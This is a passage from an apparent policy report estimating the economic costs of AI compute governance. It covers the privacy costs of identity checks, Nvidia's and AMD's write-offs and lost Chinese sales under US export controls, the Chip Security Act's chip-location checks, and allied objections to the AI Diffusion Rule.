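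After a data breach, Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairing the damage and repaying customers, or about $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected. Those per-person figures are much too high for a typical cloud customer, because the thieves had picked people with cryptocurrency to steal. Suppose that providers hold 2 million identity files, that thieves expose 1 per cent of them a year, and that each exposure does $200 of harm. The loss would be $4 million a year, much less than the Bureau's upper estimate of $171.7 million for compliance.

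These invented figures cover only theft, not warrantless access, unwelcome uses of the data, or websites that people were too afraid to set up. An average of $200 is also a poor measure of the harm to a dissident who could go to prison if a hostile government obtained the file.

Another approach is to measure what people would pay for privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) found in *What Is Privacy Worth?* that the value shoppers put on privacy depended heavily on whether they already had it. They gave each shopper either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to the shopper's name, then offered to swap it for the other kind. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, turning down the extra $2, but fewer than a tenth of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

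The group that started with the anonymous card is probably more relevant to an identity rule, because most cloud customers have never shown their provider a passport. But a gift card reveals much less than a passport and two years of access records. Shoppers who accept $2 are also thinking about themselves, and have no reason to consider the readers who lose a dissident website when its owner gives up.

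Whether the loss of privacy should change the decision depends on how large it is for each person and how many people are checked. Under the narrow rule, a loss of $100 for each of 10,000 people would add $1 million a year to a review cost of about $2.25 million, and the rule would still be low-regret. Under the broad rule, suppose that providers asked 20 million people a year for documents, most of them Americans, and that each would have paid $10 to avoid it. The loss would be $200 million a year, which is more than the Bureau's upper estimate for compliance and would more than double the cost of the rule.

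Many civil libertarians would reject this arithmetic altogether because they see protection from unjustified searches as a right that other people's gains cannot override. An account of the premium can respect that view by describing warrantless access and exclusion separately from the dollar total. It should also specify whose privacy it counts, because the proposal's heaviest duties concerned foreigners, who had no vote on it, and a tally limited to Americans would leave out most of their loss.

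## Lost chip sales

Export licences involve the largest dollar figures in the debate over compute governance, because refusing one can stop a sale worth billions. The refusal costs the seller less than the full value of the sale if the seller finds another buyer, or if the original buyer's own government would have blocked the purchase anyway.

### How a licence rule became a $4.5 billion charge

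Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, keeping its performance within the US export limits at the time. On 9 April 2025, after Nvidia had sold the chip for more than a year, the US government told the company that exports to China would need a licence. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Its official reason, according to Nvidia's stock-market filing (Nvidia, 2025), was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

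A licence requirement formally allows sales that the government approves, but nobody knew how many licences it would grant, if any, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. There was also no grace period for selling existing stock, as executives complained on Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

Nvidia therefore had H20s it could not ship and binding orders with suppliers for more. Under accounting rules, a company can't value inventory at more than it expects to get for it, so Nvidia had to write its H20s down. In April it warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, but the final charge was $4.5 billion because it reused some materials. The charge covers what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on the chips and excludes what customers would have paid for them.

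Nvidia (2025) reported the lost sales separately in its quarterly results on 28 May. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| April warning | Up to $5.5 billion | Expected write-off |
| Actual charge | $4.5 billion | Cost of stock and supplier orders |
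| Unshipped orders, to 27 April | $2.5 billion | Revenue |
| Expected loss, next quarter | $8.0 billion | Revenue |
| Effect of the charge on adjusted profit | $3.7 billion | Profit after tax |

The last figure is $0.8 billion smaller than the charge because the charge reduced the company's taxes, so governments in effect bore the difference.

The $15 billion total of the charge and the missing revenue counts some of the loss twice. Suppose the $4.5 billion had paid for exactly the chips in the missing $10.5 billion of orders. Selling them would have earned Nvidia $6 billion before its other expenses. Instead it lost $4.5 billion, so the rule left it $10.5 billion worse off. If Nvidia had not yet paid for some of the chips, the loss would be smaller, because it could avoid the cost of making them.

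AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, had a similar chip for China, the MI308. In April 2025 AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million, and in May it told investors to expect $1.5 billion less revenue that year. The expected shortfall was about 4 per cent of the $34.6 billion AMD took in that year.

Both companies later recovered part of what they had written off. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter to July 2025, and reversed $180 million of its charge. AMD obtained licences, sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, and reversed about $360 million of its own.

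### Chinese sales up to late 2026

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of the H20 and MI308 to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia still sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 per cent share.

The government collects its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and eligible ones incur a 25 per cent import duty when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

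Nvidia's H200 sales to China started slowly. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). These sales made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $890 million (ifeng, 2026, *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*).

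Sales to China improved the next quarter, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there, about 2 per cent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. China had supplied about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. In November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

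If the tariff applied to the full price of those $2.4 billion of chips, the US government collected $600 million. Apart from the cost of the detour and paperwork, the tariff is a transfer. If Chinese buyers paid more to cover it, a tally of American costs should count part of the $600 million as a gain.

### Could Nvidia sell the chips to someone else?

When chips are scarce, a seller that loses one customer can sell to the next in the queue. Critics of the industry's loss figures rely heavily on this point.

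Suppose a company can make 1 million chips a year. Each costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. Chinese customers order 200,000 of them, but a new rule blocks those orders before the company makes the chips. The company's loss depends on how many chips other customers are waiting to buy.

| Orders waiting elsewhere | Chips redirected | Revenue lost | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (full capacity) | 200,000 | None | None |
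| 100,000 | 100,000 | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| None (spare capacity) | None | $6 billion | $4 billion |

If the company is already producing at full capacity, it sells as many chips as before. The Chinese customers go without, and other customers get their chips sooner. If it has spare capacity, it loses the whole $6 billion of revenue but saves $2 billion in manufacturing costs.

Redirecting the chips may only postpone the loss. If the waiting customers would have bought next year anyway, and the company has spare capacity by then, it sells 200,000 fewer chips next year instead. The company avoids the loss only if the shortage lasts or those customers would otherwise have given up waiting. It may also get a lower price without Chinese buyers bidding, in which case other customers gain what the company loses.

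Nvidia's position in 2026 looked much closer to the top row than the bottom one. In August, Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reported that the company forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for the next financial year and warned of memory shortages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported that it had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory. By the end of the next quarter, its total supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company short of customers wouldn't sign contracts like those. If the AI boom ended, though, Nvidia would be left with enormous orders for parts, and the loss of its Chinese customers would hurt it much more.

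The argument works less well for the H20s that already existed in April 2025. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell the chip elsewhere, because it had only an estimated 14 per cent of the computing speed of Nvidia's high-end model. Nvidia said the H20 had no market outside China. The later $650 million sale shows that Nvidia overstated this, but the buyer took only a small part of what China would have bought. Fortune (2025) observed that Nvidia never explained why it valued the inventory at zero instead of selling it to other customers.

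The write-off is therefore a fairly certain loss, but the $8 billion of expected revenue is a poor measure of what Nvidia ultimately lost. Nvidia could find other uses for factory time and memory that had not yet gone into H20s. In the quarter when it lost the $8 billion in sales, its total revenue was $46.7 billion, about $1.7 billion more than it had forecast.

A grace period would probably have avoided most of the write-off, but it would also have let Chinese companies stock up on the chips the government wanted to keep from them.

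### Washington's restrictions and Beijing's

Nvidia would have lost some Chinese sales even if the US government had approved them all. In July 2025, soon after the government signalled that it would license the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and then discouraged companies from buying it. They cited, among other things, proposals in Congress to make exported chips report their location.

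In 2026 the Chinese government restricted H200 imports too. It relaxed the limits enough for ByteDance and Tencent to receive some of the chips in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

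A rough calculation separates the two governments' effects on sales. Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, and ifeng reports a limit of 100,000 chips for each. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, those 1 million chips would be worth $25 billion. Nvidia's sales over the two quarters to October came to at most $3.3 billion, or 13 per cent of that. American licensing limits therefore do not explain most of the remaining $21.7 billion, although the tariff and the conditions on each licence may have put some buyers off.

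At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong are worth $15 billion. Nobody is using them, and they are losing value as newer models come out. A worldwide tally should include that waste but attribute most of it to Beijing's import policy.

The United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell its most powerful Blackwell chips in China, so American policy directly blocks those sales. But China might have rejected many of the chips anyway. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia could sell in China under the American rules. If each government would block a sale on its own, lifting only one government's restriction gains the seller nothing. An American ban on H200s would therefore add almost no cost in any quarter when China was refusing to import them.

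China blocks some American chip sales partly in reaction to US export controls. It had been subsidising its own chip industry since at least 2014, well before the first AI chip controls, so it would probably have favoured domestic suppliers anyway. But suddenly losing access to American chips gave it a much stronger reason to stop depending on them. Some of the blocked sales are therefore an indirect cost of the controls, though there is no reliable way to estimate how many.

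The cause of the losses before July 2025 is easier to identify. China was still buying H20s freely, so the American rule caused the $2.5 billion of unshipped orders and most of the write-offs.

### Two wider estimates

Lost sales may hurt ordinary suppliers more than Nvidia, which is unusual in having more demand than it can meet. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, uses data on who supplies whom to compare American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers.

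The affected suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not cover. The economists found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries. This weakens the assumption that a blocked sale always goes to another buyer.

The economists estimated what investors thought the controls would cost by measuring abnormal returns, which are share price movements beyond what a company's usual relationship with the market would predict. By this measure, affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent in the 20 days after an announcement, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also later received less bank lending, earned lower profits and employed fewer people.

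The $130 billion is closer to a lump sum than an annual cost, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, it is equivalent to losing about $10 billion a year for ever. The figure covers controls on many technologies, not just AI chips, and leaves out any gains to competitors who picked up the business.

The other estimate comes from *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. It models a much more drastic policy, under which American chipmakers lose the Chinese market entirely. The paper forecasts that they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent, and the industry would support more than 80,000 fewer jobs.

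ITIF's scenario includes chips for phones, cars and washing machines, which no AI safety measure would need to block, so it is best read as an upper limit on first-year losses. In its estimate, research spending falls by $14 billion when revenue falls by $77 billion. That is about 18 cents per dollar, close to the share of revenue that American chipmakers usually spend on research. So ITIF assumes that companies cut research roughly in proportion to lost sales, which is the effect critics of export controls worry about most.

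### Would American chipmakers fall behind?

The worry is that American companies would sell fewer chips, spend less on research as a result, and improve their chips more slowly. Meanwhile, Chinese rivals would have a protected home market and use the income from it to improve their own chips. Eventually they would compete abroad as well, and American sales would fall further. If this happened, the controls would also undermine compute governance, which relies on the United States and its allies dominating the supply of advanced chips.

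In May 2025, Nvidia's management said the company was shut out of a $50 billion Chinese market, according to *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025). The Decoder reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was warning of serious consequences for the American technology industry.

So far Nvidia's accounts are good evidence against the research part of the loop. In the quarter of the H20 write-off, it spent $4.0 billion on research and development, 47 per cent more than a year earlier. In the quarter to October 2026 its operating expenses, which are mostly research, were $9.2 billion, up 57 per cent. Nvidia also paid shareholders $28.1 billion that quarter through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses, so it is not holding back on research for lack of Chinese customers.

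An older forecast also looks too pessimistic. In a 2020 study for the US chip industry's trade association, the Boston Consulting Group predicted that the restrictions already in place would reduce US chipmakers' world market share by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 48 per cent, within three to five years. The US government then tightened the restrictions considerably, but the trade association put the share at about 50 per cent in 2024. This doesn't prove the controls were harmless, because the AI boom may have hidden a loss. But anyone who repeats the forecast should explain why the share didn't fall.

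The evidence is weaker for smaller companies. A supplier with thin profits and a bank reluctant to lend can't withstand losing a customer as easily as Nvidia can, and the New York Fed results suggest that some smaller companies did suffer. If those companies make specialised tools or components, the lost research could matter more than the lost revenue.

The Chinese half of the loop is harder to dismiss. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips and would find it expensive to switch. Once Chinese developers have adapted their software to domestic chips, they may not come back even if Washington relaxes its rules. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert, made this prediction in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Xiang pointed out that running a finished model often doesn't require the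 best hardware. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has also moved its chip software to open-source development, which should make switching easier.

Chinese chipmakers have struggled mainly to make enough chips, not to find buyers. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate American and allied rules keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and those rules probably hold Chinese chipmakers back more than reduced competition from Nvidia helps them.

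Selling more American chips might not break the loop either. The Chinese government limited H200 imports in 2026, when the US government was willing to allow them and Chinese companies wanted more computing power. This suggests that China will protect its chipmakers whatever American policy is, though it might have felt less need to if the US had never imposed export controls.

### How much of the loss is a cost of AI safety?

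The rule that AI-safety insurance bears only the costs nobody would have incurred anyway makes a difference of billions of dollars a year here.

On a strict reading, the lost chip sales caused by worries about losing control of AI are close to zero. The government said it restricted the H20 because of the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and the administration that imposed the restriction had revoked the previous president's AI safety order three months earlier. It is hard to believe that this administration would have allowed the sales if nobody had worried about losing control of AI. Most of the controls since 2022 would probably also have been imposed without that worry.

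On a more generous reading, one could treat the controls as a safety measure and count their whole cost, since safety advocates support them and Amodei's plan for slowing AI development relies on keeping them. The cost then depends on how large the Chinese market would have been and how much of the blocked production went to other customers.

Nvidia's expected loss of $8 billion a quarter comes to $32 billion a year. AMD's figure adds about $2 billion. Nvidia's estimate of a $50 billion market is a higher starting point, and probably too high, because Chinese rivals would have won some of it. With a gross margin of 70 per cent, close to what Nvidia would have earned in early 2025 without the H20 charge, the annual loss of profit would be:

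| Blocked revenue | If four-fifths of the chips find other buyers | If none do |
|---|---|---|
| $34 billion a year | $4.8 billion | $24 billion |
| $50 billion a year | $7 billion | $35 billion |

The middle column seems more realistic for 2026, given the memory shortage. The right-hand column would become more relevant if demand for AI chips fell. The four-fifths figure is a guess. Neither column subtracts the sales Beijing would have blocked anyway, and doing so would reduce every figure, perhaps by a lot. The 2025 write-offs add a one-time cost of roughly $5 billion to the middle column. Much of that sum is already counted as lost revenue in the right-hand column.

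These figures cover American companies only, and leave out what Chinese buyers lost and what Huawei gained.

Any military or commercial advantage over China counts as a co-benefit on the generous reading, but supporters can't claim it on the strict one. That advantage could be large enough to cancel the cost or too small to notice.

In January 2026 the US government, which cared mainly about competing with China, decided to allow H200 sales there in return for a tariff. If Congress now blocks such sales, and would not have done so without the votes of legislators worried about AI safety, the strict answer would change and the lost profit would belong in the safety premium. For the H200, that loss might be very small while Beijing keeps turning the chips away, but it would be much larger if China started buying again and the ban stayed in place.

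## Tracking chips after they are sold

An export licence lets the US government block a sale, but a buyer who has received a chip can resell it or ship it to another country. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would require regular checks on AI chips after export, so that missing chips are noticed sooner.

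The checks look cheap, perhaps tens of dollars for a $30,000 chip. They could cost much more in lost sales if foreign buyers came to see American chips as tools for surveillance or remote control.

### The bill in December 2026

The Act has become more flexible since Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed audits and company certifications as alternatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*.

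In June, Huizenga offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to include the Act in the bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Scott had not signalled support before. The defence bill the US House published on 8 December still needed votes in both chambers.

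Negotiators may have changed details of the June version, but Faisal similarly describes the agreed measure as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring.

### Inspections, attestations and signals

The June version lets the Commerce Department choose among three kinds of check, combine them, or approve another method that gives similar confidence. The Department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. Each kind of check would give people different work to do:

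| Check | Chipmaker | Data-centre owner | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Supply records of what it sold and to whom | Open the site and escort inspectors | Send inspectors or supervise private ones |
| Company attestation | Supply sales records | Keep control of the chips and regularly confirm that none are missing | Decide which companies to trust |
| Location signal | Write secure software | Run the software and keep it connected | Set standards and follow up failed checks |

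Inspections are the most familiar way to track chips, but the bill requires only "periodic" ones. Rehman objects that owners who know the date can hide the evidence, and wants random or short-notice inspections. These would catch more smuggling but disrupt more work.

Attestations suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad. The company would have to show that it securely controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. It might have to supervise repairs done by a local firm, and it could find old chips harder to resell.

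A trusted server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which no other chip could produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within a hundredth of a second, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further. This should usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it might not show which side a chip near a border is on.

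A chip that does not reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. The June version therefore gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure.

### What the checks might cost

The June version requires the Commerce Department to analyse the costs and report within 210 days of enactment, but it contains no cost estimate. Until that analysis exists, the best substitute is an example with explicit assumptions.

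Suppose American companies export 1 million AI chips a year, and 5 million are in use abroad. Suppose also that 1 per cent of those in use fail a location check each year for innocent reasons, and that each failure takes two hours to resolve at $118 an hour. The hourly rate is the one the Bureau of Industry and Security used for managers in its cloud proposal, and the other figures are invented.

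| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 engineers at $500,000 each | $25 million |
| Servers | 200 at $20,000 each | $4 million |
| Government staff | 50 officials at $200,000 each | $10 million |
| Failed checks | 50,000 at $236 each | $11.8 million |
| **Total** | | **$50.8 million** |

Spread over 1 million chips, the total comes to about $51 per chip, or 0.17 per cent of a $30,000 price. Even if the total were ten times higher, it would add less than 2 per cent.

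The cost per chip depends heavily on how many chips a company sells. A small chip designer that exports 10,000 chips a year and needs 25 engineers for the work would pay $1,250 per chip for engineering alone, or about 4 per cent of the same price. It could avoid much of this cost if Commerce let its customers use inspections instead, or if several companies shared the software.

Inspections cost more per chip at small sites. If a visit costs $25,000, including travel and the owner's staff time, that is $2.50 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $250 per chip at a site with 100.

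A location check involves only a few short messages, so it should use almost no computing time. An inspection could cause more downtime if the owner has to switch machines off to read serial numbers. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, shutting down 10,000 of them for four hours would cost $80,000, more than three times the cost of the visit. Inspectors could avoid most of that by checking a sample or coming during scheduled maintenance.

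Some of this spending might be useful even if no AI crisis occurs. The June version mentions better inventory management, which could help owners find lost or stolen chips. It also asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips that carry the checks. If each extra sale brings $20,000 of profit, about 2,540 extra sales a year would cover the $50.8 million, making the checks worthwhile even without a crisis. But the Department would only have to make recommendations, and while chips are scarce, an extra sale to one country mostly replaces a sale somewhere else.

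Congress would probably have passed the Act anyway to stop chip smuggling to China. If so, very little of the cost should be attributed to AI safety.

### Is location checking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said otherwise. According to Newsroom America, he recalled that they reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

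Foster's account is useful but far from conclusive. Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also co-leads the bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it, and so has a reason to remember the conversation favourably.

Both statements could be true. Nvidia may be able to build a system that smaller members of the association would struggle to build. An engineer who says "we can do this" may also mean that a chip can report its country under normal conditions, while the association may be worried that a determined smuggler could tamper with it.

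The association's objection is a weak argument against the whole bill. Inspections and attestations are established and tested methods, and the June version requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. If location signals did not work, Commerce could rely on the other methods. The objection is a stronger argument against requiring location signals for every chip within a year.

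### Nvidia's own tracking

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check in person that chips are where they are supposed to be.

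This is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, because Nvidia has now committed publicly. It also suggests that Nvidia, at least, has already paid much of the engineering cost. Under the usual baseline rule, a law that requires what Nvidia already does would add little to its costs.

The baseline is not entirely clear, though. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported the announcement as Huang prepared for questions from Congress about how the company's chips had reached China. Nvidia may have acted partly because it expected the Act to pass, in which case some of the cost of its programme is a cost of the Act.

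The programme is also still small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July. If all of that had come from chips at $30,000 each, the company would have sold nearly 3 million. Extending the software to every foreign customer would mean more support staff and more failed checks to investigate, even if the code needed few changes.

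### Fear of a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of backdoors, or hidden ways into a computer system, in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence.

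Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a public post that chips should never have backdoors or "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers would eventually find a way to use them. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding feature. Fleet Intelligence began as optional, user-controlled software in December 2025, but it will become mandatory for foreign neoclouds, so Reber's distinction will reassure them less.

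The June version offers buyers some reassurance by stating that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But it does not forbid them, and a suspicious buyer might notice that the Department could require "enhanced" mechanisms later. An outright ban on remote shutdown would be more reassuring, but it would also remove a tool that some supporters of compute governance might want in an emergency.

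Surveillance is a more realistic worry than a secret backdoor. A location signal reveals roughly where a chip is and when it is online, not what it is computing. But the June version would also let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which could give the US government a fairly detailed picture of other countries' AI industries. Inspections and attestations could supply the same information, so dropping the signals would not remove the problem.

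### Has the fear cost any sales?

In August 2025, Nvidia said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical issues eased. It sold about $50 million worth. The backdoor accusation could have cost Nvidia at most the shortfall, roughly $2 billion to $5 billion, that quarter.

The true figure is probably much lower, and could be zero. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and it blocked other Nvidia products. When it relaxed its limits in 2026, ByteDance and Tencent accepted H200s, even though Nvidia had by then released software that could show where its chips were. This suggests that official permission mattered more to Chinese companies than fear of tracking. The proposal in Congress gave Beijing a convenient justification, but no lost sale can be confidently traced to it.

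Past warnings that lost trust would hurt sales are not fully reliable. After Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes in 2013, the think tank ITIF predicted that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Customers did not leave en masse. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, though it might have grown faster without the scandal.

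If distrust lost American chipmakers even 1 per cent of the million exports in the example, and they found no other buyers, they would give up $200 million in profit, about four times the cost of the checks. The June version allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, but only if it also finds that they are inconsistent with national security and that its other export powers are inadequate to deal with competition from foreign chips.

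Buyers may also be considering what rules could come next. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. A failed check could then stop a chip from working, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared. Mistakes would also become much more expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, a fault that stopped a million chips for one day would cost $48 million, nearly as much as a year of the location checks in the example.

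## Friction with allies and Gulf partners

America's partners have objected most strongly to limits on who may buy chips, not to how the United States tracks them. Their objections peaked in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and would have extended chip licensing to almost the whole world.

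### Three tiers and a cap

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Nearly unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Subject to a national cap |
| Third | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

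The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) capped each second-tier country's chip imports between 2025 and 2027 at a combined 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and then refuse them. It could double the cap for a government that gave Washington security assurances.

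CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, converts the cap into 49,901 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion. Each buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those did not count towards the cap. A company that met strict security standards and cut its supply ties with China could get a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. (Large American cloud companies had an easier route.)

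Because the cap measured speed, it would have allowed fewer chips of each new generation, such as about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s. The total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, while first-tier countries could have kept adding more. CSIS describes the aim as keeping second-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models, whose training compute it puts at 10^26 FLOP. The basic cap didn't guarantee this, since 49,901 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete a training run of that size in 58 days. But the country would have had to give its whole three-year allowance to one developer.

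Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports an estimate by CH++, a Swiss science and technology group, that the cap would have allowed Switzerland about 16,500 of the newest chips. The 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60 per cent of them. The national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Chips delivered before 2025 didn't count toward the cap, so Switzerland could have added more than four machines as powerful as Alps.

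The Swiss supercomputing centre said it had enough chips for now but was worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had set no caps for those years because, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), security needs and the AI industry were changing too quickly. For Swiss researchers, the uncertainty after 2027 was probably a bigger problem than the cap.

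The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule.

### How partners reacted

The rule put 10 European Union countries in the first tier and 17 in the second. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, issued the same day, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records members' complaint that the tiers undermined the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely. A company might have needed American permission to move more than a small quantity of chips from Munich to Kraków.

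Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made the same complaint in a joint statement, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025). All three belong to NATO and had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS suggests that Washington was also judging how well each country could stop chips from being re-exported.

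Poland objected even though the cap was far above its needs. Government sources quoted in Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025) said the country was using less than 10 per cent of its new limit. Poland's foreign ministry raised the matter with the American ambassador, according to its *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). The news site Froggyweb reported that Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, called the decision "irresponsible" and said the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason for it.

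The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, was also puzzled and asked whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow development in Switzerland.

Official reactions from India, Israel and Southeast Asia are much less well documented, and most claims of resentment there come from analysts. In February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Modi jointly promised to identify obstacles to building American AI infrastructure in India, which falls well short of a protest. CSIS expected India and the Gulf states to accept the limits in public and resent them in private. That may be right, but private resentment is hard to check.

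### What changed and what analysts expected to change

The documented consequences of the Diffusion Rule were small, largely because it never took full effect. Governments spent time on protests and meetings. The Swiss government hired Akin Gump, a Washington law and lobbying firm, to help it get full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. The firm's fee is not public, and the contract reportedly also covered tariffs.

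No cancelled data centre can be firmly traced to the rule, but the predicted losses were large, especially in Malaysia. CSIS cites projections that Malaysian data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. Operators who couldn't get those chips would have been left with expensive cooling and power systems they didn't need. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have exceeded a separate limit on the share of an American company's computing power allowed in any one second-tier country.

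The rule was meant to limit some of that capacity. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. If American officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad, preventing those leases would have been a purpose of the rule as well as a cost to Malaysia.

In January 2025, experts quoted in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) also warned that countries would buy Chinese chips instead. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, then withdrew the remarks within a day. The purchase would have been small for a country expecting gigawatts of new data centres.

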